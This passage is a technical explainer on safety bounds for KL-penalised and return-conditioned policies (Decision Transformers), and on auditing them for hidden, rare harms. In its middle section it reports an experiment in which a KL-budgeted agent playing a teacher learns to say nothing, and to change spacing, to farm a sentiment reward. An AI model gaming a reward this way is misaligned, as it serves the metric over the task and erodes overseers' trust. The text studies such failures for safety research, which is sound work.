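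Imitation training reduces the divergence from the people to the imitator, and the penalty limits the divergence from the agent to the imitator. Together they still don't limit the divergence from the agent to the people, because KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Suppose people never take a certain action, while the imitator and the agent both take it with probability 0.005. The divergence from the people to the imitator is then about 0.005 and the divergence from the agent to the imitator is zero, but the divergence from the agent to the people is infinite.

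An imitator may give probability to something that people never do, because in a new situation it has no evidence about what they would do, and a careful predictor shouldn't rule much out. Cohen and colleagues make this precise with *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised predictor that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express. It gives a hypothesis with a program of ℓ bits a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler hypotheses start with more weight.

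The argument for the first theorem takes any hypothesis about how people behave and constructs a second one, which makes the same predictions until some event E first happens and then predicts near-perfect pursuit of the agent's reward. The second hypothesis needs a program that is longer by Δ bits, which describe the reward, the event E, how close to the maximum reward to get, and some fixed code for planning. Until E happens, both hypotheses predict the data equally well, so the second keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. This is true for every hypothesis, so when E occurs, the imitator gives a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to a switch to reward-seeking. An agent that makes the switch therefore has a KL divergence of at most Δ bits from the imitator.

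If Δ were 30 bits, the imitator would give the switch a probability of about one in a billion, and an agent with a lifetime allowance of 21 nats could switch permanently. The agent can also save its allowance by imitating people until a suitable event occurs.

More demonstrations barely help. The amount of data doesn't appear in the theorem, and it matters only because more of the simple events have already occurred in a longer history, so the remaining ones take more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

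A limit on total variation distance, the difference in probability that Pinsker's inequality bounds, would be worse than a KL penalty, because an agent under such a limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for its stated reward, even if the imitator is perfect. This is another reason to doubt that guarantees based on Pinsker's inequality offer much safety.

#### A teacher that stops talking

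No computer can run Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in Mixtral, an open-weight language model. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's. A small sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and that score was the agent's reward. An episode lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Mixtral also served as the imitator, and the agent's design enforced a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode. The researchers ran four experiments with the 10-nat budget, setting aside one in which the agent had learned little, and three with the 20-nat budget.

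The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the classifier gives an empty reply a neutral 0.5. An agent with 20 nats used much of its budget on the first few empty lines. After that, Mixtral itself assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing it used almost none of the remaining budget. These agents also switched from double to single spacing, which fits more replies, and hence more rewards, into an episode. Agents with 10 nats stayed silent only part of the time.

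A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the imitator gives it a probability of one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". They conclude that the agent was probably further from the people who wrote Mixtral's training data than from Mixtral. Nobody counted such conversations, so this is a guess about the data, but it seems reasonable.

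The researchers also had GPT-3.5-turbo compare transcripts. It preferred plain Mixtral's teaching to the 10-nat agents' in 85% of pairs, and to the 20-nat agents' in 89%. When the researchers doubled the episode length and kept the total budget fixed, the average divergence per token halved. But silence was about as common as before with 10 nats, and more common with 20. A developer who watched only the average per token would have thought the longer conversations were closer to human ones.

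The experiment confirms only part of the theory. The agents exploited silence, a simple behaviour to which the imitator still assigned some probability. Silence also happened to earn high reward, but the experiment doesn't show that high-reward strategies are generally simple, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge.

### From reinforcement learning back to conditioning

Training with a KL penalty and conditioning on a return have closely related ideals. The KL penalty aims for the exponential weighting described earlier, while conditioning uses a yes-or-no weight. For either ideal, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) separates two ways to fail, which are choosing the wrong target distribution and approximating the right one badly. The 1/p bound deals with the target, so a learned policy can still fail by approximating it badly.

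The approximation errors differ because the methods minimise the divergence in opposite directions. Supervised training averages the log ratio over the actions of the exact policy, and reinforcement learning averages it over the actions of the learned one. The second average rises more when the learned policy adds probability to actions the exact policy rarely takes. In the worked example, where the exact policy does harm with probability 0.0001, a divergence of 0.1 nats in the reinforcement learning direction allows a harm rate of about 0.023, which is lower than the 0.096 allowed in the supervised direction but still 230 times the limit.

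The imitator's ignorance carries over in full. A return-conditioned network learns from the same kind of loss, and it meets unfamiliar situations whenever the target and the state don't go together, as when the robot still needs 8 points with seven parcels left. The missing triangle inequality carries over as well. A developer might cap the learned policy's likelihood ratio against the *learned* base policy, since that is the only base policy available to compute with. If the learned base policy gives a 0.005 chance to something that no porter would ever do, a factor of 100 on top of it allows anything up to half the time. (Cohen and colleagues' own remedy is an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure.)

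Cohen and colleagues' agent tried out behaviours over millions of steps and kept those that earned reward, so it actively searched for places where the imitator was too permissive. Supervised training on a fixed log involves no such search. A return-conditioned network may give a harmful action far too much probability, but its training does not reinforce that error when the action scores well.

Exact conditioning also amplifies unlikely behavior much less than a KL budget allows. If an imitator gives the silent teacher a probability of 1 in 22,000, conditioning its output on the top 1% of scores can raise that to at most 0.45%, while an agent with a KL budget of 10 nats can be silent every time. But retraining a return-conditioned policy on its own episodes, as in the Online Decision Transformer, reintroduces the search for reward.

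## Choosing a target return the model can handle

A low training loss doesn't show how a network uses the target return. Some networks ignore it, some blend the behaviour of neighbouring returns, and some fail when it exceeds every return in the log. The operator can avoid some of these problems through the choice of target. But operators commonly set the target above every logged return, where the 1/p bound gives no guarantee.

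### When the network ignores the target

A network that ignores the target return learns the base policy. Every likelihood ratio is then 1, so the expected cost equals the base cost whatever return the operator requests. The policy is as safe as the demonstrators but performs the task no better than they do.

Training often ends up here because ignoring the return costs so little. In one state, it raises the loss above its minimum by

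Σ P(g | s) × KL(π(· | s, g) ‖ β)

where π is the exact conditional policy and the sum runs over returns. A return of probability p makes no action more than 1/p times as likely, so its KL divergence is at most log(1/p), and it adds at most p × log(1/p) to the loss. For a return that one episode in a thousand earns, that is 0.007 nats. For the robot's last parcel, a network that uses the return perfectly has a loss of 0.297 nats, and one that ignores it has a loss of 0.358.

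*Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) measured the effect in policies that condition on *advantage*, how much better an action is than the policy's average one. The researchers replaced the true advantages with random numbers and compared the gradients, the directions in which training changes the network's weights. The two gradients were almost identical, so training did little to make the network use the advantage input.

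Decision Transformers are especially prone to this. They compute the action from the token for the current state, so the return can influence it only through *attention*, the mechanism that mixes information between tokens. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) found in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* that the first layer's attention went mostly to states. They also tracked the return-to-go during episodes of Ant, a simulated four-legged walker. The return-to-go ends at zero if a policy earns exactly its target, but for every target they tried, it fell in a nearly straight line to far below zero because the policy kept earning reward at the same rate after reaching the target.

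Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decision ConvFormer*, set the return to zero at run time. On a dataset for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the Decision Transformer's score dropped only slightly. The score of their own design, which replaces attention with short filters over neighbouring time steps, fell by more than 40%. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, they removed the Decision Transformer's attention module, which is the only path from the return to the action. The model scored 39.5 without the module and 39.8 with it.

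*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) tested several return-conditioned models at targets 100 reward points apart, with 30 episodes at each target. In HalfCheetah, the scores barely changed as the targets rose. On the "medium" dataset, which comes from a policy about a third as good as an expert, the Decision Transformer's root-mean-square gap between target and result was 29.2 points on the usual 100-point scale. A policy that scored 43 every time, whatever the target, would have a gap of 29.7 if the targets covered that scale evenly.

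These results conflict with the original paper, in which Chen and colleagues reported that HalfCheetah returns matched their targets almost perfectly. The choice of data may explain some of the difference. Yang and Zhang measured a gap of only 19.8 when the log mixed medium and expert runs.

Operators can't depend on a network to stay safe by ignoring its target return. It may ignore the target in most states and respond strongly in a few, and an average score won't show which states those are. Operators who see no response are also likely to raise the target further.

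### Borrowing from other returns

When few episodes earned the requested return, a network that does use the token has to learn partly from episodes with similar returns. Suppose 20 of the porters' 10,000 shifts scored 10 and 480 scored 9. Conditioning exactly on a 10 has a limit of 10,000/20 = 500. A network that can't tell the two scores apart imitates all 500 of these shifts, so it is conditioning on "at least 9", which has a limit of 10,000/500 = 20.

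The same holds for any weighted average of exact conditional policies. If the network gives weight v(h) to the policy for return h, with no negative weights and a total of 1, then

likelihood ratio ≤ largest value of v(h) / P(h | s)

because the chances of the different returns after any one action add up to 1. Blending in proportion to how common the returns are gives the lowest limit.

Borrowing can make the policy safer than a literal copy of the log. If one of the 20 perfect shifts included a freak accident unrelated to the score, copying those 20 shifts would repeat the accident 5% of the time, while copying all 500 would repeat it 0.2%.

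It can also introduce actions that never led to the requested return. Suppose that porters handed a parcel to a visitor to carry, which never counts as a delivery, in only 12 shifts, all of which scored 9. The exact conditional policy for a score of 10 would never do this. The blended policy does it in 12 of 500 shifts, or 2.4%, which is 20 times the porters' own rate. That is within the limit for "at least 9", but an operator could not rule out the behavior by checking that it never occurred in a perfect shift.

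In Chen and colleagues' experiments with 1% of the usual Atari data, the Decision Transformer scored 106.1 on Pong, compared with 85.2 for imitating the whole log and 2.5 for imitating only the top tenth. Most of the skill on Pong therefore came from general imitation, including of poor play, and conditioning on the return added a smaller gain. Conditioning made a much bigger difference on Breakout, where imitating the whole log reached only about half the Decision Transformer's score.

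Continuing a trend is riskier than averaging. If the network sprints on 25% of deliveries at a target of 9 and 40% at a target of 10, a straight line through those points reaches 100% at 14. This gives the policy for 10 a weight of 5 and the policy for 9 a weight of −4. The formula above doesn't allow negative weights, and no bound like 1/p holds with them. Real networks rarely follow straight lines, so their behavior beyond the data is harder to predict than in this example.

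### Targets above every recorded return

If no episode in the log earned the target return, the estimate of p is zero, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and the 1/p bound is infinite. The demonstrators may still be able to earn a return just above the highest one logged. But if none of 10,000 episodes reached that target, the rule of three puts p below 0.0003 with 95% confidence, so the bound is above 3,000.

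Researchers routinely ask for such returns. Chen and colleagues set their Atari targets at either one or five times the highest return in the dataset. *Decision Transformer vs. Decision Mamba* (2024) used five times the maximum for all 12 of the games it lists. Its target for Pong was 105, although a game ends at 21 points. Kim and colleagues tried six targets per task, up to 20 times the default for locomotion and 100 times the default in a maze, and reported the best score. In *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe setting the starting target above the theoretical maximum as general practice, but add that extreme values hurt performance.

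Subtracting rewards as the policy earns them doesn't bring a target far above the recorded returns back into range. In the Decision Mamba comparison, the highest recorded return for the game Qbert was 640, and the target was 3,200. A policy that equalled the record would finish with 2,560 still to earn, so every decision in the episode would be conditioned on a future return that no demonstrator ever achieved. Low targets can cause problems too. Once Tanaka and colleagues' Ant had exceeded its target, the network was conditioned on negative future returns.

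#### What networks do with impossible requests

In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) compared the Decision Transformer with RvS, the small, plain network from Emmons and colleagues. They conditioned both on expert returns, which most of their datasets did not contain. On the HalfCheetah "medium-replay" data, recorded while an agent trained to medium skill, the Decision Transformer scored 34.5 and RvS scored −0.4, about what random actions earn.

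Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the Decision Transformer still performed well when given a target return beyond those in the data because attention let it ignore the target. To test this, they joined each return to its state in a single token, so the network could no longer ignore the return. Performance then followed the target closely within the range of returns in the data and fell quickly beyond it.

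RvS's ability to handle high targets also depended on the quality of its training data. On Walker, another simulated robot, it handled them when trained on medium data or a mix of medium and expert data, but not when trained on medium-replay data, in which most episodes scored poorly.

Some networks score higher when given a target return above any in the log. Chen and colleagues found that high targets in the Atari game Seaquest could produce scores above the best recorded episode, and Kim and colleagues' design lost less of its score than the Decision Transformer did as targets rose. These are good results for performance, but higher scores don't measure hidden cost. A policy that beats every demonstrator may be combining safe habits in a new way or doing something the demonstrators avoided.

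#### Giving unseen targets a defined meaning

As part of their remedy, Nguyen and colleagues add a penalty during training. They take episodes from the top 5% of returns, add random amounts to those returns so that the starting return equals or exceeds the dataset's maximum, and penalise the network if its actions at the raised returns depart from the recorded ones. Combined with extra weight on high-return episodes, this raised RvS's score from −0.4 to 40.4 on the HalfCheetah medium-replay data.

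The penalty also provides a limit for requests that otherwise had none. Nguyen and colleagues choose the random amounts so that each top episode's raised starting return is spread evenly over the same band. Within that band, the return carries no information about which top episode it came from, so the ideal policy responds to any request there by imitating the whole top 5%. At the first step of an episode, before any extra weighting, this gives a limit of 20. The limit does not cover requests above the band, and it applies only to policies that sample their actions, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' networks output a single value.

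A simpler option is to replace any target above the dataset's maximum with the maximum. Nguyen and colleagues object that this stops a model from improving on its data, but an operator concerned with safety partly wants that restriction. The maximum also isn't always the best target. RvS did best on one Walker dataset at 80% of the maximum and on two others at the maximum. If only one of 10,000 episodes reached the maximum, the 1/p limit is still 10,000, so a percentile target that several hundred episodes reached is much safer. The operator's software should also compare the return-to-go with the log at each step, since bad luck can make an ordinary target impossible.

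In the original method, a person sets a target return for each game, as *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) points out. Lee and colleagues' Atari network instead draws its own targets from the returns it predicts, with exponential weighting toward higher ones. It should therefore mostly choose targets it predicts are possible, but the weighting magnifies errors in the prediction. Suppose the network gives a probability of 1 in 100,000 to a top score that nobody has earned (a scaled return of 1) and the rest to a scaled return of 0.2. With κ = 10, it would choose the impossible score as its target at about 3% of steps.

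### Making the policy respond

Yang and Zhang's Q-Align DT directly trains a network to respond to its target return. It uses a *Q-function*, a second network that estimates the return that will follow an action. During training, the method shifts the target up or down by a random amount and compares the estimated returns of the actions produced with the original and shifted targets. If the higher target produces the action with the lower estimated return, the method adds a penalty equal to the difference. Otherwise, the penalty is zero.

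The Q-function also has to learn what happens at high targets, so Yang and Zhang update it using the actions the policy would take if its target were raised by a fixed amount. In their HalfCheetah tests, larger increases generally improved the score but slightly worsened the match between target and result.

The table gives the typical gap between the target return and the return achieved in Yang and Zhang's tests. RADT is Tanaka and colleagues' redesign of the Decision Transformer, and QT is a method that pushes actions towards higher Q-values at every target.

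| Dataset | Decision Transformer | RADT | QT | Q-Align DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 30.9 | 50.2 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 29.2 | 25.2 | 28.1 | 12.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 19.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 | 1.2 |
| Average of nine datasets | 21.4 | 18.6 | 34.2 | 9.0 |

Q-Align DT clearly responds to its target return. Higher targets made the simulated cheetah run faster, and Yang and Zhang could make it track chosen speeds, a task it had not been trained on, by changing only the target return.

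However, Yang and Zhang's Theorem 5.2 shows that, for a fixed Q-function and data that cover every action, the policy approaches the action with the highest Q-value as the target grows without limit. They present this as robustness, since an absurdly high target then leads to a sensible high-value action instead of erratic behaviour. They are right for the stated reward, but always taking the highest-valued action is maximisation, which quantilizers were designed to avoid. On the last parcel, the robot would always sprint, which gives a likelihood ratio of 100, while exact conditioning on an on-time delivery keeps the ratio to at most 10. With continuous actions, the ratio has no upper bound.

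A second theorem shows that, with a large enough shift in the target, training converges to the best policy *within the support of the data*, meaning the best one that uses only actions the demonstrators sometimes took. An action that appears once in a million decisions is still within the support, so the policy may take it every time.

The bound can fail at moderate targets too, because Q-Align DT's penalty can move the policy away from exact conditioning. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' two-action example, raising the target from 0.9 to 1 makes exact conditioning switch from the steady action to the gamble, which has a much lower average return. Q-Align DT penalises this fall in return as the target rises. Correcting it improves the average return, but the resulting policy no longer follows Bayes' rule, so the proof of the 1/p bound no longer applies.

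Methods such as QT are worse in both respects. Yang and Zhang explain that QT's average gap is larger than the Decision Transformer's because these methods push towards high-value actions whatever the target. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) shows in a small experiment that following the Q-function can produce actions absent from the training data. The paper presents this as an advantage, because a Decision Transformer alone can't find a better action than the ones it has seen. But when an action's base probability is near zero, the likelihood ratio has no useful upper bound.

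#### Aiming for the target instead of the maximum

*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the Q-function more cautiously. Its method samples several targets close to the requested one, generates a candidate action for each, and takes the candidate whose estimated value is closest to the request. It therefore rejects actions with estimated values far above the request as well as those with values far below it.

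Choosing among candidates this way keeps the limit finite if they come from exact conditional policies. Choosing among N candidates makes an action at most N times as likely as it is in an average draw, as with keeping the best of N answers. If every nearby target has a limit of 10, then 16 candidates give a limit of 160. When the requested return exceeds every candidate's value, the closest candidate is the one with the highest value, so the method picks the best of N. The factor of N still holds in that case, which is an advantage over Q-Align DT at extreme targets. Errors in the generator remain, and choosing among candidates can multiply them by up to N.

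*Classifier-free guidance*, a technique from image generation, strengthens the response without a Q-function. *ACG* (2025) gives the formula for robots that follow language instructions. With a return in place of the instruction, it is

π_guided(a) ∝ π(a | s, g) × (π(a | s, g) / π(a | s))^λ

where π(a | s) is the network's output without the return. At λ = 0 this is ordinary conditioning, and larger values exaggerate whatever difference the return makes.

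For exact policies and an event E, guidance is the same as weighting each action by P(E | s, a)^(1+λ), so the limit becomes one over the average of that weight under the base policy. For the robot's last parcel, λ = 1 raises the limit from 10 to 36 and the rate of sprinting from 10% to 36%. As λ grows, the rate of sprinting approaches 100%. An operator who uses guidance therefore needs to recalculate the limit, even if the target hasn't changed.

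### Where the return enters the network

RADT changes the architecture but not the training loss. It takes the returns out of the main sequence and uses them in two separate modules. The first uses attention that can look only at returns, so the network can't give all its attention to states. The second uses the current return to rescale and shift the numbers that represent each state and action. On the Ant medium-replay data, RADT cut the average error from 23.2 to 3.5, on a scale where the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100. On the HalfCheetah medium data, the error barely changed, from 36.9 to 36.3. A policy that always earned a return in the middle of the range would have an error of 28.6.

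RADT's results also depend heavily on which targets are tested. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, Tanaka and colleagues measured an error of 1.8, while Yang and Zhang measured a gap of 50.2 for the same design. The two measures differ, but so do the targets. Tanaka and colleagues used targets between the bottom 5% and the top 5% of recorded returns, whereas Yang and Zhang went up to expert returns, so most of their targets were well above the returns in this dataset. A policy that matched every target up to 41 and then stayed at 41 would have a gap of about 26. If it instead scored zero on every target above 41, the gap would be about 56. RADT's 50.2 suggests something close to a collapse, like the one Nguyen and colleagues saw when they forced a transformer to use its target return. Such designs prevent the policy from ignoring its target, even when the target is far too high.

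Two designs from 2026 simplify the input. In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that the differences between successive returns-to-go are the past rewards. If the history of observations and actions contains everything relevant to the decision, only the latest return-to-go adds information. Their network processes observations and actions first, then uses the latest return-to-go to rescale and shift the result before choosing an action. Merely hiding the earlier returns-to-go from attention helped much less.

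The same group's later SlimDT also removes the return from the sequence, and combines it with the states either before or after the transformer. Attaching the return directly to the state worked poorly, as did the standard way of feeding one sequence into another. The researchers think this is because a return contains little information compared with a state. Rescaling after the transformer worked best for locomotion, while a modified form of attention before it worked best for a simulated hand.

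None of these changes alters the exact conditional policy the network approximates, so a change in architecture can only move the network closer to the 1/p bound or further from it. Better tracking of the target is weak evidence of which has happened. Yang and Zhang found that adding a small filter to their model's attention cut the gap on the medium datasets from 14.2 to 9.2, while the best score hardly changed. Two networks can achieve the same return at high targets but behave differently at others, and hidden costs can vary just as freely between networks with the same return.

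### Tokens with only two values

A developer can avoid extrapolation by giving the network a label instead of a number. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) trained language models on text in which a program had scored each sentence or line. Those scoring at or above a threshold began with a token meaning "good", and the rest with one meaning "bad". To generate text, the researchers started with the "good" token and blocked the model from producing the "bad" one. They used this method to try to reduce toxic language, personal information and badly formatted code.

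The operator can't request more than "good", and the threshold determines how common that label is. If 95% of segments earn it, exact conditioning can make a segment at most about 1.05 times as likely. The limit is higher for a whole text. If each of 100 segments independently has a 95% chance of being good, only 0.6% of texts have all good segments, so exact conditioning can make a text up to about 170 times as likely. A stricter threshold raises this limit further.

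These experiments don't test the bound on *hidden* cost, because they measured the same kinds of content that the labels described. If the labels are accurate and the network uses them, toxic text should become rarer under the "good" token, while the bound only guarantees that it stays below a multiple of its base rate. A test of the bound would count a harm that the scoring program ignores, such as false medical advice in a model trained with labels only for toxicity, and compare its rate under the "good" token with its rate in the training text.

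*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) reports that the tokens also reduce the model's general capabilities. It tentatively attributes this to ordinary text lacking the tokens, which makes that text unfamiliar to the model.

Robotics has adopted similar labels. *ALIGN* (2026) describes two recent systems for controlling robots from camera images and language. One converts learned scores into "positive" and "negative" labels, and the other estimates an action's advantage and thresholds it into a yes-or-no label. If half the recorded actions in a state are positive, exact conditioning on "positive" can at most double the probability of any action there. This limit is far tighter than the one for a target of five times the best recorded return, but a network's output can be as insensitive to a label as to a numeric target.

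## Testing whether a trained policy respects the bound

An audit of a return-conditioned policy starts with the log and three networks: the learned policy, a learned base policy, and a model that predicts returns. Some checks only involve reading probabilities from these networks. Others involve retraining the policy or running it many thousands of times, preferably in a simulator. All of them apply only if the policy samples its actions.

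### Estimating p in each state

To check a policy against the 1/p limit, an auditor first needs p. If a state recurs often in the log, p is roughly the share of episodes from that state that went on to reach the target. The *Clopper-Pearson interval* gives the uncertainty in such a count. It contains every probability that would make the observed count neither surprisingly high nor surprisingly low. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies this interval to harmful text.

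| Episodes that reached the target, out of 10,000 | Estimated limit | 95% range for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 18 to 22 |
| 30 | 333 | 230 to 490 |
| 3 | 3,333 | 1,100 to 16,000 |
| 0 | none | above 2,700 |

The auditor should compare the policy's cost with the top of this range to show that the policy breaks the limit, and with the bottom to show that it stays within the limit. With fewer than about 30 supporting episodes, the two ends differ by more than a factor of two, so the auditor should flag the target.

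Most logs rarely contain exactly the same state twice, so the auditor needs the model of returns to estimate p. The auditor can test the model on held-out episodes. Of the states where it estimates p near 5%, about 5% should lead to the target. But a model can be well calibrated on average and still be badly wrong in some states. In the broken-lift example, a model that did not account for the lift would estimate p as 0.5005 on every trip. It would look perfectly calibrated because about half of all trips arrive on time, even though p at a broken lift is 0.001. The auditor should therefore check calibration separately for conditions that affect success. This takes a lot of data when success is rare, since a p of 0.001 means about 30,000 held-out cases are needed to get 30 successes.

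These estimates tell an operator which targets to refuse, but not how the network behaves at the others.

### Comparing the policy with the base policy

For a single decision, the auditor checks whether

log π(a | s, g) − log β(a | s) ≤ log(1/p)

using the learned policy for π and the learned base policy for β. For a top-5% target, the right side is log 20, or about 3.0. If there are only a few actions, the auditor can check them all. Otherwise the auditor should sample actions from the learned policy, because the log contains only what the demonstrators did. If 2% of the policy's probability lies on actions above the limit, 150 sampled decisions have a 95% chance of including one.

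Adding the left side over an episode reveals errors too small to notice in one decision. A ratio of 1.05 passes easily, but a hundred of them multiply to about 130. In a deterministic task, a total above the starting value of log(1/p) means that the network or one of the estimates is wrong. In a random environment, even the exact conditional policy can exceed that value, as it did at the broken lift. The operator's limit for the episode still doesn't hold in that case, but the auditor needs the checks on single decisions to tell whether learning error caused the excess.

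The learned policy's own probabilities aren't estimates, since they determine what the policy will do. The measurement error comes from the other two networks. Let the excess be the log likelihood ratio minus log(1/p), and mark estimates with "est":

measured excess − true excess = log(β / β_est) + log(p_est / p)

Suppose porters leave a fire door open once in 10,000 decisions. The learned base policy gives this action a probability of 0.002, and the learned conditioned policy gives it 0.02. The measured ratio is 10, which is below the limit of 20, but the true ratio is 200. Errors in this direction are likely because training penalises added probability only weakly. The two networks also learn from the same log, often with the same architecture, so they may well overestimate the probability of the same actions. Passing the test is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. Small errors also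 accumulate over an episode. A bias of 0.03 nats per decision in the log ratio adds up to 3.0 nats after a hundred decisions, which is the entire allowance for a top-5% target.

If an auditor can name an action, counting how often it occurs in held-out data can help check the probability the learned base policy assigns to it. For example, if the policy assigns the open-door action a probability of 0.002 in each of 10,000 held-out decisions, the expected count is 20. If the action occurs only once, the policy overestimates its probability.

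### Averaging over returns

Exact conditional policies, weighted by how often each return occurs, average to the base policy. To test whether a learned policy does the same, the auditor picks a state, runs the policy once for each possible return, weights the outputs using the model of returns, and compares the average with the learned base policy. The robot's last parcel has two possible returns, so the test takes two runs. The faulty policy sprints 20% of the time when asked to be on time. Even if it never sprints when asked to be late, its weighted average is 2%, twice the porters' rate of 1%.

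A close match has a useful consequence. No term in the average is negative, so if the average for an action is at most (1 + ε) times its base probability, then at every return

π(a | s, g) ≤ (1 + ε) × β(a | s) / P(g | s)

One comparison therefore covers all the recorded returns. It has to use ratios, because an average harm rate of one in a thousand and a true rate of one in a million differ by less than 0.001, even though the first is a thousand times the second.

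A mismatch doesn't prove that the policy breaks the bound, since the extra probability may be small or may belong to returns that nobody will request. A network that ignores its target return matches perfectly, so a match doesn't show that the network has learned what the return means. Returns that never occur in the log have zero weight, so the test gives no information about targets above the highest logged return. The test also relies on the learned base policy, so it misses any error that the two networks share.

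### Planting a marked action

The auditor can avoid estimating the base rate by creating an action whose rate is known. Suppose the auditor uses a deterministic simulation of the hospital and edits 10 of 10,000 recorded shifts so that the robot blinks its headlamp twice before the last delivery. The auditor adds enough reward to those ten shifts to put them in the top 5%, makes the simulator give the same bonus for the double blink, and retrains the policy.

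Double blinks now occur in 0.1% of demonstrations. With a top-5% target, the limit is 20 times that, or 2%. Exact conditioning would reach this limit, because the selected 500 shifts include all ten with a double blink. If the retrained policy double-blinks in 60 of 1,000 runs, its measured rate is 6%, three times the limit. A policy with a true rate of 2% would produce 60 or more double blinks less than once in a trillion such tests. Even 30 would be suspicious, since the same policy would produce 30 or more in only about 2% of tests.

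The marked shifts need high returns for the test to detect learning error. If only five of them reached the top 5%, an exactly conditioned policy would blink in 1% of runs, and a trained network could blink twice as often without exceeding the 2% limit. The task also has to be deterministic, because in a random one, chance can push even an exact policy above 2%.

Passing this test rules out only large errors. If the policy blinks 18 times in 1,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true blink rate is about 1.1% to 2.8%.

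Passing is also weak evidence about harms that nobody planted. The training data contained ten clear examples of the blink, so training directly adjusted the probability the network gives to blinking. Errors involving actions that appear nowhere in the log are more worrying, because training discourages those actions only indirectly. A real harm may also be a combination of ordinary actions, none as distinctive as a blink. If thirty different planted actions all passed, the rule of three would limit the share of violations to 10% among similar actions, but the auditor has no reason to think that hidden harms are similar.

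In a variant that tests the more worrying kind of error, the auditor adds a control that no demonstrator ever used, such as a horn. The base probability is zero, so the limit is zero for any target, and a single honk is a violation. The auditor can read the probability of honking in each state from the network's output, without waiting for a honk. Most networks give every action some probability, so this test will nearly always find a violation, and the important measurement is its size.

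### Measuring rare harms directly

If the auditor can recognise a harm, the most direct test is to run the policy and count the harmful episodes. Suppose the demonstrators cause harm once in a million episodes and the operator asks for the top 1%, so the limit is 0.0001. Showing that the policy stays below this limit takes about 30,000 runs without any harm. Measuring a rate of 0.0001 to within about 10% takes about a million runs, because it requires about a hundred harmful ones.

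The runs must use the same random sampling as the deployed policy. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. When the model always chose its most probable next word, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

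A measured harm rate doesn't always show whether the policy broke the limit. If the only evidence about the porters is 10,000 shifts without harm, the harm rate of the policy for the top 1% would have to exceed 0.03 before the auditor could call it a violation. The measured rate is still useful because the bound was supposed to limit harm.

#### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs needed. The auditor samples from a second policy, the *proposal*, which does harm more often, and weights each run by its probability under the tested policy divided by its probability under the proposal. The average weight, counting harmless runs as zero, estimates the tested policy's harm rate. Suppose that rate is 0.0001 and each harmful run is 5,000 times as likely under the proposal, so that half the proposal's runs do harm. Each harmful run then has a weight of 1/5,000, and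 a hundred runs are enough for a good estimate.

The method fails when the proposal rarely produces some kind of harm that the tested policy causes. Suppose the tested policy blocks a fire exit in 1 of every 100,000 runs and hits a patient in 9, for a total harm rate of 0.0001. The proposal blocks the exit in half its runs but hits a patient in only 1 of every 100,000. In 99 out of 100 audits of 1,000 runs each, no patient is hit, and the estimate is about 0.00001, ten times too low. In most of the remaining audits, one patient is hit, and that run has a weight of 9, which raises the estimate to about 0.009, ninety times too high.

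Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that the number of runs needed is roughly exp(KL), where the KL divergence runs from the tested policy's *harmful* runs to the proposal. For the example, that gives about 25,000 runs, which is too low because collisions appear only once in 100,000 runs. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that the theorem is more precise than this rule of thumb. The theorem includes a margin for error, and it guarantees an average error below 10% only with at least 10,000 times exp(KL) runs, although Chatterjee and Diaconis say their upper bounds may not be tight.

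They also warn against using the spread of the observed weights to decide when to stop. In 99 of the 100 audits above, every harmful run has the same weight, so the estimate looks extremely reliable. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the observed weights can't show whether the sample missed harmful paths. The problem gets worse for longer runs, because a run's weight is a product of ratios over all its steps.

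Angell and colleagues limit the ratios in two ways. They mix some of the original model into the proposal at every step, and they switch back to the original model after the opening of an answer. If half of each step's probability comes from the original model, no step can multiply the ratio by more than 2, but ten steps together can still multiply it by up to 1,024. Steps after the switch leave the ratio unchanged.

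#### Recent methods for language models

A Decision Transformer with discrete actions produces an episode much as a language model produces text, so methods for estimating the probability of rare text should also work for rare episodes if the auditor has a simulator. Angell and colleagues create a proposal distribution to sample from by computing the difference between a model's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, then adding it while the model writes. Their method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities near 0.0001. The method requires access to the model's weights.

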